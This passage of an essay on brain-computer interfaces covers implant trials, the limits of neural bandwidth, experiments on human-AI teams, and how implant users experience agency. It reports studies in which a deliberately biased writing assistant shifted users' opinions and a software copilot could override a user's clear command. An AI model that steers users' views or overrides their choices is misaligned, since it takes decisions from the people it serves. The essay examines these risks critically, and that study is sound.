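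Over nearly two years, he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and he kept a full-time job. He communicated 1,960,163 words, at an average of 56 a minute. At the same five bits a word as the typist, he conveyed about 4.7 bits per second and about 9.8 million bits in total, which is roughly what one human retina sends to the brain in a second.

Card and colleagues also tested him on sentences shown on a screen. When he tried to speak aloud, the system got more than 99 percent of the words right, at about 31 words a minute. He found it less tiring to mouth the words silently, which raised his speed to about 50 words a minute but reduced accuracy to 96.5 percent.

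Everyday use was less accurate. He rated 53.3 percent of his sentences as entirely correct and another 26.1 percent as mostly correct, and he fixed 12.9 percent himself. Part of the gap comes from rating whole sentences instead of single words. His sentences averaged about eleven words, and if each word has a 96.5 percent chance of being right, an eleven-word sentence has only about a 68 percent chance of being entirely correct. Fatigue, speaking rate and topic also affected the results, and he used an older decoder for most of the period.

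People can also type by attempting finger movements. Live in the Future's *110 Characters Per Minute, 1.6% Errors* reports on two participants in BrainGate, a consortium of universities and hospitals. One, with 384 electrodes, typed 110 characters a minute, and the other, with 128, typed 47. The article attributes the difference to the additional electrodes, but the slower typist has ALS, and two people are too few to separate the effect of the electrodes from that of the disease. Assuming one bit per character, the faster typist produced about 1.8 bits per second.

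Attempted speech and typing both involve trying to move. Inner speech, the words people say to themselves, does not, so it is harder to decode which words a person wants to send. Jiang writes that recent systems can reconstruct the meaning of language that people imagine or perceive. But a word can be active in the brain because someone is reading it, suppressing it or considering it along with several others. The physician with the muscle disease might think of six proteins in a minute and want to ask the AI about only one.

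Jiang therefore argues that a user must select and confirm a decoder's output before it counts as something they said. A system that predicts words well can reduce the number of confirmations, but Jiang expects the speed of confirmation to matter more as decoders pick up more unspoken thought. A link that sent everything would be faster but would also send things its user had decided not to say.

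### Writing to the brain

Devices that write to the brain have achieved much less. Stimulation can produce feelings of pressure and tingling, which convey only simple facts, such as which finger is touching something and how hard.

Early attempts to restore sight used electrodes in the eye to stimulate the retina's surviving cells. Zheng and Meister, citing a review from 2020, write that all the recipients remained legally blind. The main companies making these implants went out of business and left patients with unsupported hardware in their eyes. Anyone considering a permanent link to an AI would depend on the link's manufacturer in the same way.

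Neuralink plans to bypass the eye and stimulate the visual cortex. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists a human vision trial as upcoming and says the company has put a first visual implant into a blind cat. In the podcast, Musk said that the restored vision would have low resolution at first and might eventually be sharper than human eyesight. He also said that implants could probably help with memory, but Neuralink lists no trial for that.

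Even perfect artificial vision would not give the physician what she hopes to get from merger. The AI could display its explanation of her disease in her visual field, but she would still have to read it, at the same 28 to 45 bits per second as on a screen. For the answer to arrive as a thought, the device would have to create activity in her brain that meant a particular protein to her. That would require knowing how her brain represents proteins and how that representation connects with everything else she knows about them.

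Jiang similarly argues that copying activity from a pianist's brain into another person's would not make that person a pianist, because the pattern would have to suit the second person's hands, muscles, senses and past experience. Stimulation might speed up learning a physical skill, but the learner would still have to practice. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write purely factual knowledge into a brain, so this argument does not rule out the physician's hope.

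### Merge Labs' ultrasound

Merge Labs plans to use ultrasound to read from and write to the brain, according to a company statement reproduced by Live Forever Club. The founders told Core Memory that they would begin with reading, using ultrasound to detect what neurons are doing and proteins to strengthen the signal. They have not described the full procedure, but earlier research suggests how it could work.

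Neurons would first have to make the proteins, which probably means giving them new genes. The Verge Today's *Sam altman merge labs brain computer interface startup hire* repeats a Bloomberg report that the company was considering gene therapy for its first product. A Caltech thesis, *Acoustically Targeted Gene Delivery for Non-Invasive Neuroengineering*, describes one way to deliver the genes. Researchers load the genes into harmless viruses, inject the viruses into the blood, and then use ultrasound to loosen the blood-brain barrier at a chosen spot so that the viruses can get through. The thesis extends the screening of suitable viruses to primates and leaves human trials for future work.

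The neurons would then produce a reporter protein, which makes some feature of a cell visible from outside. The thesis uses gas vesicles, protein shells that reflect sound because they contain gas. Mikhail Shapiro, one of Merge Labs' founders, is known for this kind of work. *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams* (Buntz, 2025) describes his gene-encoded "acoustic reporter" cells as a possible way to read intentions without electrodes. An ultrasound scanner would pick up the echoes, and software would decode them as it now decodes electrical signals. The echoes would have to change quickly as the neurons' activity changed. Ordinary ultrasound imaging of brain activity follows blood flow, which lags behind the neurons by a second or more and is therefore too slow for a decoder that needs a new estimate every 80 milliseconds.

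Writing would require a different protein that makes a neuron fire when sound waves reach it. The Scientist's *Researchers Use Ultrasound to Control Neurons in Mice* reports that a team has done this in living mice with genetically engineered neurons. The Salk Institute (2026) announced in April that it would receive up to $41.3 million in government funding, over up to five and a half years, to develop the technique into therapies for conditions such as nerve damage outside the brain.

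BCI.INTEL's *Merge Ultrasound BCI* lists Merge Labs' device as preclinical and says the company has published no human data. The company would have to show that its proteins can track human neurons fast enough through a skull, and that the genes are safe in the brain. Ultrasound might spare users the surgery that an electrode requires, but new genes in millions of neurons might be much harder to remove than an electrode, which a surgeon can take out.

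### What the trials can show about healthy users

Implants are closer to the market than Merge Labs' method. On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the trial is for people with ALS and that the company has had more than 30 participants to date, compared with 21 in January. Neuralink has not said how many people will take part or when the trial will end. Live in the Future reports that China's regulator already approved a rival implant, Neuracle Technology's NEO, in March 2026 for adults with spinal cord injuries in the neck.

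Healthy people can learn from these trials how often surgery causes harm, how long electrodes keep working and how much recalibration a decoder needs. The experience of Card and colleagues' participant suggests that an implant can remain useful for nearly two years.

The benefits are harder to transfer to healthy people. A man who can barely speak gains a great deal from an implant that lets him produce 56 words a minute. A healthy person who switched to it would talk at about a third of the 160 words a minute that Zheng and Meister cite as a comfortable pace for spoken presentations. With a cursor, the best Neuralink participants match or slightly exceed a typical mouse user, so a healthy person might gain a little speed but would need brain surgery to get it.

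Musk accepts that the first implants should go to people with injuries or disease, because they have the most to gain from a device that will always carry some risk. He would consider healthy users once thousands of people had used implants for years with minimal harm. He also wants to give paralyzed people faster communication than anyone has naturally, which would directly test his disagreement with Zheng and Meister. The participants would have to compose their own sentences, since copying text or clicking on lit squares doesn't require deciding what to say. They would also have to confirm that the sentences were what they meant. If they could keep this up at 100 bits per second, Zheng and Meister's limit would be wrong. If better implants kept leveling off near the speed of ordinary conversation, the limit would probably lie in the brain, and healthy users would face it too.

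## Controlled experiments on what a human adds to an AI

A faster link to an AI would help people keep up only if they had something to contribute. Researchers test this by giving the same task to people alone, to an AI alone, and to people working with the AI. These teams are merged only in the loosest sense, since the people use the AI through a screen. But if a team does worse than its AI alone, advocates of merger have to explain why a closer connection would make the human useful.

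Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, separate two ways of scoring a team. They write P(H) for the human's performance, P(A) for the AI's and P(H+A) for the team's:

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Suppose the physician alone chooses the right treatment in 50 of 100 cases, an AI alone in 80, and the two together in 70. The AI augments her by 20 cases, but synergy is −10, so her patients would do better if she left the decision to the AI. The argument that merger lets people keep up with AI holds only if synergy is not negative, because otherwise the merged person does worse than the same AI alone.

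### Human-computer chess teams

After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov proposed that humans and computers play as partners. In León, Spain, in 1998, he and Veselin Topalov played each other, each using a PC. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. The machines checked tactics for both men, which removed Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

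In 2005 Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Kasparov reports that the mixed teams dominated even the strongest computers, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs running three computers at once. Kasparov credits their skill at directing the computers to look deeply into positions.

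The teams' advantage looks smaller in Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which covers the eight main freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008. Regan used a stronger engine from 2013 to evaluate 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places when he ranked performances by how often they matched the engine's top move, but they did slightly worse than the computers when he ranked them by the size of their errors.

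Engines kept improving, and in a large freestyle event in 2017 an engine finished first and the best human-computer team third. Correspondence chess shows the change most clearly, because its players have days to think about a move and may use any engine they like. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023), the 32nd world champion, describes older games that he won with moves whose value lay further ahead than the engines of the time could calculate. By the time he won the title, engines built on neural networks had closed most of that gap, and he finished with only two wins, one of them due to a clerical error. In another game he spent 37 moves getting a single pawn to advance. He then gave up his plan because its next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed his opponent to claim a draw.

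Nobody won a game by better play in the next final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, lists 126 draws and ten wins, and all ten wins came about because a former champion died during the event. Ten players shared the title. Human thought did not give any player a win over another player's engine, but this doesn't prove that the humans contributed nothing. No engine entered alone, and if good play by both sides always leads to a draw, even a valuable human contribution would not show in the score.

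Ciancarini and Pareschi think the human's useful role has changed. They cite a study by Krakowski and colleagues in which chess skill predicted results less well once strong engines entered play, while skill at selecting and tuning the engines began to matter. When an AI is far better at a particular decision, they argue, a human has many more chances to spoil its choice than to improve it. People may still help by setting objectives or handling exceptions. On that account, an enhanced physician should choose which disease to attack and leave the design of the molecule to the AI.

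A chess simulation suggests that human judgment might still help with single moves. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) paired Maia, a program that imitates human players, with Leela, a superhuman engine that learned by playing against itself. The pair had a high potential for synergy if something picked the right partner at the right moment. Shoresh trained a network to do the picking, and it outdid a chess expert. Because software decides when to use the human-like part, the system is a small working model of an AI with human components.

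Chess has also produced a case of self-enhancement. Schut and colleagues, whose work Ciancarini and Pareschi describe, extracted concepts missing from human play from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four elite grandmasters, who then played better without a machine. The physician who asks to understand her cure likewise wants to learn something from a superhuman system and be able to use it herself.

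### Averages over many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than humans working alone. Compared with whichever of the human or the AI was better alone, they scored −0.23, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would land at about the 41st percentile of the better one's solo scores.

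The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger alone. Teams did better than the human by 0.46 when the human was stronger, but worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Teams also lost when choosing among fixed options (−0.27). They gained when creating something, such as a text or an image (0.19), though that gain could be due to chance.

One set of experiments shows the pattern on two tasks, with the same design and the same AI accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 55 percent and teams 69 percent, so the teams would have done better by always agreeing with the AI. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people scored 81 percent and teams 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to overrule it.

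This is bad news for merging with a superintelligence, which would almost always be the stronger partner. If the pattern held, the physician could avoid the loss by never overruling the AI, but then she would have no say in the choice. The pattern may not apply to a merger, however. In more than 95 percent of these experiments the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, and only three assigned separate parts of the task to each partner in advance. The analysis also excluded tasks that a human or an AI cannot do alone but can do together, and a merger might help most with those.

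Most of the AI in those experiments was also primitive by current standards. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, screen them and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, the agents had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI teams beat unaided humans by 0.53. Only 171 results included a test of the AI alone, and in those the teams scored −0.35 relative to the human or the AI alone, whichever did better, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18.

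The two intervals overlap, so the loss may not have grown, but better AI has not removed it. Teams did better when the partners divided the work, although that finding is exploratory and other features of the experiments might explain it. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, so probably few of the experiments used the models of late 2026.

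### Physicians and forecasters

In one of the more realistic trials, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 general physicians to write treatment plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Each physician took six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The score gave more weight to errors that could do more harm.

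Access to AI raised the physicians' scores, but many AI systems alone still scored higher. Physicians who used the AI exchanged an average of 1.8 rounds of messages with it and left many of its sound recommendations out of their plans. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to them, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' own plans or GPT-5.4's recommendations to them alone. So the physicians knew things that the AI had missed. The calculation doesn't show that the combined plans would have scored higher than the best AI systems in the study.

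Earlier medical trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes two by Goh and colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In the second, physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer, and they did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians improved whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but they showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

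Forecasting is a useful test because nobody can look up the answer. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked 346 managers, three trained investors and a range of AI models to predict which of 30 technology projects still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise more. A perfect ranking would have a correlation of 1 with the final results. The humans' rankings scored between 0.04 and 0.45, and the best model's scored 0.74. Combined human and AI forecasts were no more accurate than that model's.

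*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) is a pilot study of how people used the AI. In it, 78 people forecast real events that were open for betting on a prediction market. The score was the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, times 100, so lower was better. Giving an 80 percent chance to an event that happened would score 4, and saying 50 percent every time would score 25.

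| Forecasters | Number | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| AI models alone | 4 models | 5.5 |
| People who adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |

The people who used the AI to check a guess did worse than they would have by answering 50 percent every time. The nine who argued with it did better than the average model, and they scored higher than the other AI users on curiosity, intellectual humility and taking other people's perspectives. This is the most encouraging result here for anyone who hopes to become an enhanced human, because both the nine and the AI contributed something. But the evidence is thin, because their advantage over the AI models was marginal (p = 0.06) and Ming sorted people into styles afterwards, from notes on how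 they had worked. A planned replication will fix the categories in advance.

### When the AI changes the human's judgment

In medical diagnosis, groups combining people and AI models have been clearly more accurate than groups of either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses, by people and by AI models, of over 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups did better because people and AI models made different errors, which canceled out. The researchers combined the diagnoses statistically, so nobody had seen the AI's answer before giving their own. A person who already thinks like the AI would make more of its errors and correct fewer of them.

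An AI that helps people write can shift their opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favor one side. Their posts leaned toward that side, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards.

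Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found a similar shift on other social issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them did not prevent the shift. The suggestions also moved people more than simply reading the same kind of material did.

Expertise only partly protects people from relying on an AI when they shouldn't. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions with a language model's help. The invitation did not mention that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it when they should not have.

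These experiments matter for merger because the human half is supposed to supply the wants and the final judgment. Someone who accepts a sentence on a screen can see that software wrote it. If the physician's link delivered suggestions as thoughts, she might lose that cue, and her agreement with the AI would be weaker evidence that it was right.

### A proof and an attack from autumn 2026

People now take part in AI's work to very different degrees, as two research results show. In October 2026, Anthropic published a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a central logic problem in computer science, and reported that one of its Claude models had found the core of it with no human input. In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an older form of RSA, a widely used encryption method.

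Neither the RSA project nor the 3-SAT project was a controlled experiment, so the first doesn't prove that experts still add something, nor the second that they don't. To learn what the experts added, DeepMind would have to run the same agents on RSA without them. The 3-SAT result does show that an AI can now take the central step in a major discovery alone.

### What a screen cannot test

A brain link might remove some of the losses in these experiments. Wu and colleagues' physicians barely talked to their AI and overlooked much of its advice. A link that brought each recommendation to mind when it was needed could help, at least until the slower human part slowed the whole system down. Participants also typically work with an unfamiliar AI for a few hours, whereas a merged person might have years to learn when to trust it.

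A link would do less for a person who considers good advice and rejects it, because more bandwidth doesn't help anyone decide which of two conflicting judgments is right. An engineer could raise the team's score by making the AI's conclusions feel more convincing, so that the team performs more like the AI. The merger would then look successful on a test of accuracy, even if the human had stopped deciding anything.

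The experiments also give each team an undisputed goal in advance, such as a correct diagnosis or an accurate forecast, so a person can contribute only by getting more answers right. The enhanced physician was supposed to decide what was worth curing and which side effects were too cruel to accept. To test that contribution, researchers would have to let participants change a task's goal, then ask them weeks later, away from the AI, whether they still agreed with the change.

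## Reports from implant users on who is acting and speaking

Participants in the experiments on human-AI teams could see which suggestions came from the AI, but people who act through a brain implant can't always tell how much of an action is their own, because the brain, the implant and the software produce it together. We can still ask who set the goal, who filled in the details, and whether the person could overrule the machine.

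### Noland Arbaugh's cursor

Vance describes an AI as fused into the brain of Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first recipient. That AI is only a decoder, a program that has learned which patterns in his motor cortex go with which cursor movements. It contains no information about chess, one of his favorite games. Arbaugh studies the board on his laptop, plans his attack and moves the cursor to the piece he wants.

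Arbaugh explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast how he trains the decoder. At first the cursor moves by itself toward bubbles on the screen, and he tries to move his hand along with it. This lets the software match each direction to the brain signals that accompany it. He then takes control of the cursor, and the decoder generally gets better the longer he calibrates it.

Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first brain interface recipient, distinguishes attempted movement, in which he tries to move his paralyzed hand, from imagined movement, in which he only thinks about where the cursor should go. In a 45-minute calibration, imagined movement doesn't work for the first 15 minutes. After that, he says, the cursor seems to anticipate him. He discovered this during a game, when he looked at the next target without trying to move and the cursor shot to it. "This should not be happening," he thought. In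 The Debrief's *Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's First Brain Interface Recipient, Reflects on Neurotechnology*, he says the device may anticipate what he wants a little faster than he can think it.

Arbaugh has an ordinary explanation for why the machine seemed to choose before he did. Watching his brain signals on a screen, he saw the spikes begin before he felt himself trying to move, and he reasoned that a signal has to start before a hand can move. Aflalo (2022) found something similar with electrodes in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps plan movement. Participants decided freely when to move and reported when they had felt the urge. Their neurons encoded the decision before they were aware of it, and sometimes without any awareness at all. A decoder that picks up such signals is still acting on the user's decision, but it may act before the user has had a chance to reconsider. With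 a cursor, this means selecting the wrong square, but the consequences would be more serious with a link that sent messages or spent money.

The software has also changed what counts as a decision. About a month after surgery, 85 percent of Arbaugh's threads had moved out of position and he had lost much of his control. Neuralink restored most of that control by adjusting the algorithm, but clicking remained a problem. Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip* reported in 2024 that he was selecting things by holding the cursor still for 0.3 seconds, which means that pausing over a button to think would also select it. Arbaugh said he and the company planned to return to a click "where I initiate it".

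He still sets every goal himself. The decoder determines the cursor's exact speed and direction, but he can steer it back when it goes wrong or disconnect the implant with a spoken command. By these standards he is an enhanced human, though the enhancement restores something most people do with a hand.

### A copilot that guesses the goal

Other systems use shared control, in which software decodes the user's signals, infers what the user wants, and carries out part of the action. Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested such an "AI copilot" on three people without motor impairments and one man paralyzed from the waist down. The participants wore a cap of electrodes instead of having an implant.

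In the system's first stage, according to *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a neural network extracts features from the brain signals, and a filter uses them to predict and correct the intended movement. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) says that in the second stage, an AI with a camera observes the decoded movements, infers what the person is trying to do and helps them do it. If the arm drifts unsteadily toward one block on a table, for example, the AI can treat that block as the goal and guide the arm there. This works because most of an action follows from its goal. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer commenting on the study in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), notes that once someone has decided to reach for a glass of water, the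 remaining movements are fairly standard.

In one task, participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. With the copilot, the unimpaired participants hit targets 2.1 times as fast and the paralyzed participant 3.9 times as fast. In the other task, they used a robotic arm to move four blocks to new places. With the copilot, the paralyzed participant succeeded 93 percent of the time and finished in about six and a half minutes; he could not finish without it.

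Fernández calls the study a preliminary proof of concept, with one patient, no control group and tasks unlike those of daily life. The study also compares people's use of the cap with and without the copilot, so it measures what Ciancarini and Pareschi call augmentation, not synergy. A robot that already had the list of blocks and destinations might have needed no brain signals. The participants' contribution was to indicate where the blocks should go, which the researchers had told them.

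A copilot can also guess wrong. Whether the user can then overrule it depends on how the system combines their commands. In a simple scheme, which need not be the one used at UCLA, the software has a fixed share *a* of the movement:

movement = (1 − a) × user's command + a × software's command

If the software picks the wrong block and pushes right at full speed (+1) while the user pushes left at full speed (−1), the arm moves at 2a − 1, where a is the software's share of control. If a is 0.3, the arm moves left at 0.4, as the user wants. If a is 0.7, it moves right at 0.4, and the user's effort only slows it down. A large share helps most when the brain signal is noisy, but it also lets the software override a clear signal. Designers can reduce the share when the software is uncertain, but this doesn't help when the software is wrong with high confidence.

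Fernández says the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". That is true when the AI correctly guesses what the user wants, but users seem to care about the wrong guesses too. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* discusses systems in which one detected mental state sets off a complete, preprogrammed action. These systems can outperform direct brain control, but users preferred to have more control, which they would have no reason to do if they wanted only the glass of water.

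### Bradford Smith's replies

AI can contribute even more when the action is speech. Casey Harrell, the man with ALS whose speech implant Constantin describes, tries to say particular words, and a language model helps identify them. Neuralink is also testing a speech implant. *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) describes a company video in which Terry, the trial's third participant, communicates with it. In both systems, the person chooses the words, even if the software sometimes gets them wrong.

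Bradford Smith, who has ALS and can't speak, sometimes uses AI to draft his words. He was the third person to receive Neuralink's implant, which he uses to move a cursor. In 2025 he posted on Musk's social network X that he was typing with his brain and invited questions. One of his replies described "typing this straight from my brain" and contained several of the long dashes common in chatbot writing. He had used Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. According to Tangermann, in *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, Smith told MIT Technology Review, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

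In that exchange, strangers chose the questions, within a subject Smith had proposed. Smith gave Grok some text, Grok expanded it into full answers, and Smith posted them. Smith's role resembles that of a politician who takes responsibility for sentences a speechwriter wrote.

Smith contributed less to another exchange. When a friend asked what to give a girlfriend who loves horses, he chose an AI-generated reply suggesting a bouquet of carrots. The AI supplied both the idea and the words, and Smith recognized that the joke was good and sent it. He later spoke of it as one might speak of someone else's joke, saying, "What a creative and funny idea."

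He could have rejected the suggestion and written his own, but that would have taken longer. In a study by Pandarinath and colleagues, a woman with ALS composed text with a cursor at a speed that would produce a 100-character message in about four minutes. Smith's newer implant is probably faster, but choosing a ready-made reply would still be much quicker. A user may therefore approve a sentence that is only close to what they meant. Eran Klein, a neurologist at the University of Washington, described this to MIT Technology Review as a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

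Listeners can't easily tell whether Smith picked a message from a menu or typed every letter, because his computer reads both aloud in a copy of his former voice, which the company ElevenLabs helped to make from old recordings. Tangermann also points out that Musk controls the implant company, the chatbot and the social network, and asks whether he could influence Smith's answers. There is no evidence that Musk has done so. But in the co-writing experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, a biased assistant shifted people's opinions as well as what they wrote, so Smith's approval of a draft wouldn't entirely rule out such an influence.

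Judging by these exchanges, Smith remains the agent in his conversations, since he decides whether to speak and can refuse any draft. How much that control matters depends on how often he uses it. A record of the drafts he rejected or rewrote would show more about his authorship than the messages he sent.

### Living with an advisory implant

An implant can also give advice and leave every action to its user. *Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the fifteen people who received such a device in an Australian trial. All had epilepsy that treatment did not control. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity, an algorithm fitted to each patient estimated the likelihood of a seizure, and a handheld unit warned the patient with light and sound. The patient could then take medication, move somewhere safe or do nothing.

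Four of the six said the device gave them more confidence. A fifth ignored it and, in their words, "just kept on doing my own thing". Two women, whom Gilbert and colleagues call Patient 3 and Patient 6, had the most extreme reactions.

Patient 6 said the device was "like an alien at first". Later she compared it to a teddy bear because it was beside her every night, and finally she said "it became me". She could bathe and bake safely, she slept better, and she felt she had found herself with the device.

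Patient 3 felt that she had no control over what she was going to do, because the unit "was always beeping and always red". She became depressed again. For years she had pretended that her epilepsy didn't exist and had felt strange only during a seizure, but now she felt strange all the time.

Both women could act on a warning or ignore it, so they had the same power over the machine. Their feelings of control differed because the warnings meant different things to them, and perhaps because Patient 3's light was red more often. The other woman could use a prediction to plan her day, while Patient 3 found the predictions a constant reminder of an illness that she didn't consider part of herself.

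Gilbert and colleagues use the term self-estrangement for a person's sense of having become someone different, which they think can accompany improvement as well as distress. They are cautious even about Patient 6, who believed nothing could stop her and may have overestimated her abilities. In an earlier study of 17 people with deep brain stimulation, Gilbert and others found that patients who had felt more alienated by their illness before surgery felt more estranged from themselves afterwards. Although deep brain stimulation acts on the brain directly and the epilepsy device only gave information, people's view of themselves before the operation seemed to matter in both studies. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that researchers might decline to implant some patients who already struggle to fit their illness into their self-image. They add that six interviews can't show how common such reactions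 are or what causes them.

### When the device comes out

People who can ignore a device may still be unable to keep it. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) discusses a woman known as Patient R, who lost her seizure-predicting implant against her wishes. She described it as "a part of me" that nothing could replace.

Trial participants often agree in advance to have the device removed when the study ends. Zhao and Lin argue that this agreement may lose some of its authority. A person who has never had an implant can't know what living with one is like. If she comes to depend on it and to experience it as part of herself, removal may harm her in a way she couldn't have understood when she signed. They therefore hold that her agreement can be valid when she makes it and still not justify removing the device years later.

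One objection is that many medical treatments change people in ways they couldn't have foreseen, and doctors don't usually doubt earlier consent for that reason. Zhao and Lin accept that such change alone doesn't make consent doubtful. They think implants differ when they connect directly to the nervous system and become a person's regular means of acting, because removing them then takes away part of how the person acts. They propose asking participants for consent again at intervals and letting people leave a study without having to give up the device.

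Their argument also complicates a common reassurance about merger, that anyone who dislikes it could disconnect. Patient 6 probably would not have wanted to disconnect, and she attributed her better decisions to the device. If an implant changes what users value, their later wish to keep it is weaker evidence that getting it was a good choice. But it would be strange to dismiss the wish for that reason, since recovering from an illness also changes what people want.

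### Feeling in control without being in control

Arbaugh and Smith both treat what they do through their implants as their own actions. Psychologists call the feeling of having caused an action the sense of agency. According to *The inevitable contrast*, this feeling depends on a match between what people intend and what then happens, and scores of experiments have fooled people into feeling it for actions that something else caused.

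*Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* describes an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley. A participant and a confederate of the researchers rested their hands on a board on top of a computer mouse and together moved a cursor over pictures of objects. Through headphones, the participant heard words, some of which named the objects, and music that signaled when to stop. Participants then rated each stop from 0 (they had allowed it to happen) to 100 (they had intended it). When they had been free to stop the cursor themselves, their average rating was only 56. When the confederate had secretly forced the stop, participants were more likely to feel they had intended it if they had heard the object's name just before.

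A brain interface makes such mistakes easier because its users don't feel a muscle move. In *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, Bashford and Mehring (2016) led people to believe they were controlling a third, virtual hand with their brains. Software actually controlled the hand, regardless of their brain activity, and made the correct movement 80 percent of the time. That was enough to produce the illusion that the hand was theirs and under their control.

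False successes can also strengthen a feeling of control that is partly justified. *Mine Works Better* cites an experiment by Alimardani and colleagues in which people controlled a robot's movements through a brain interface. They rated their sense of agency at 3.1 out of 7 when the robot responded correctly 80 percent of the time, and at 4.6 when the researchers added fake successes to raise that to 90 percent. The paper also cites an experiment by Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup in which flattering feedback helped people who were bad at using an interface but made good users worse. A copilot that quietly corrected a skilled user's errors might therefore weaken the user's skill while making them feel more capable.

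Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015), in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, tested something closer to a copilot by altering the movement people saw on the screen. People normally felt less agency when that movement didn't match their decoded brain activity. But when the alteration corrected a badly controlled movement, they could still feel that the movement was theirs, because they judged mainly by what they saw and the cursor was going where they wanted.

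A user's sense of agency is some evidence of who is acting. *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) found that poorer control went with a weaker sense of agency among people who controlled a robotic hand by imagining movement. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* describes a paralyzed man whose implant moves his own hand by stimulating the muscles. His ratings of agency varied with activity in his motor cortex, which also reflected whether the feedback matched the command. *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces* reports that all seven users of a commercial headset felt they had only partial or low control. One attributed some of the key presses to "an algorithm or an artificial intelligence or whatever you call it".

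People seem better at noticing a machine's part in an action when the result is wrong than when it is right. Even errors don't always reveal the machine's part, since Zhao and Lin discuss interviews in which some BCI users blamed themselves for errors. This makes it harder to tell an enhanced human from an AI with human components by asking the person. The better the AI predicted what its user would approve of, the more its choices would feel like the user's own.

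### Few patients and much weaker AI

Nearly all of these users had a medical need that healthy customers would not share. Before his implant, Arbaugh felt he was a burden on his family. "I just draw in resources," he told Vance, "and give nothing out." A person in that position has good reason to welcome a device even if it sometimes chooses the wrong square. Arbaugh and Smith both volunteered for an experimental operation and have publicly praised the technology, so people with worse experiences might give different accounts.

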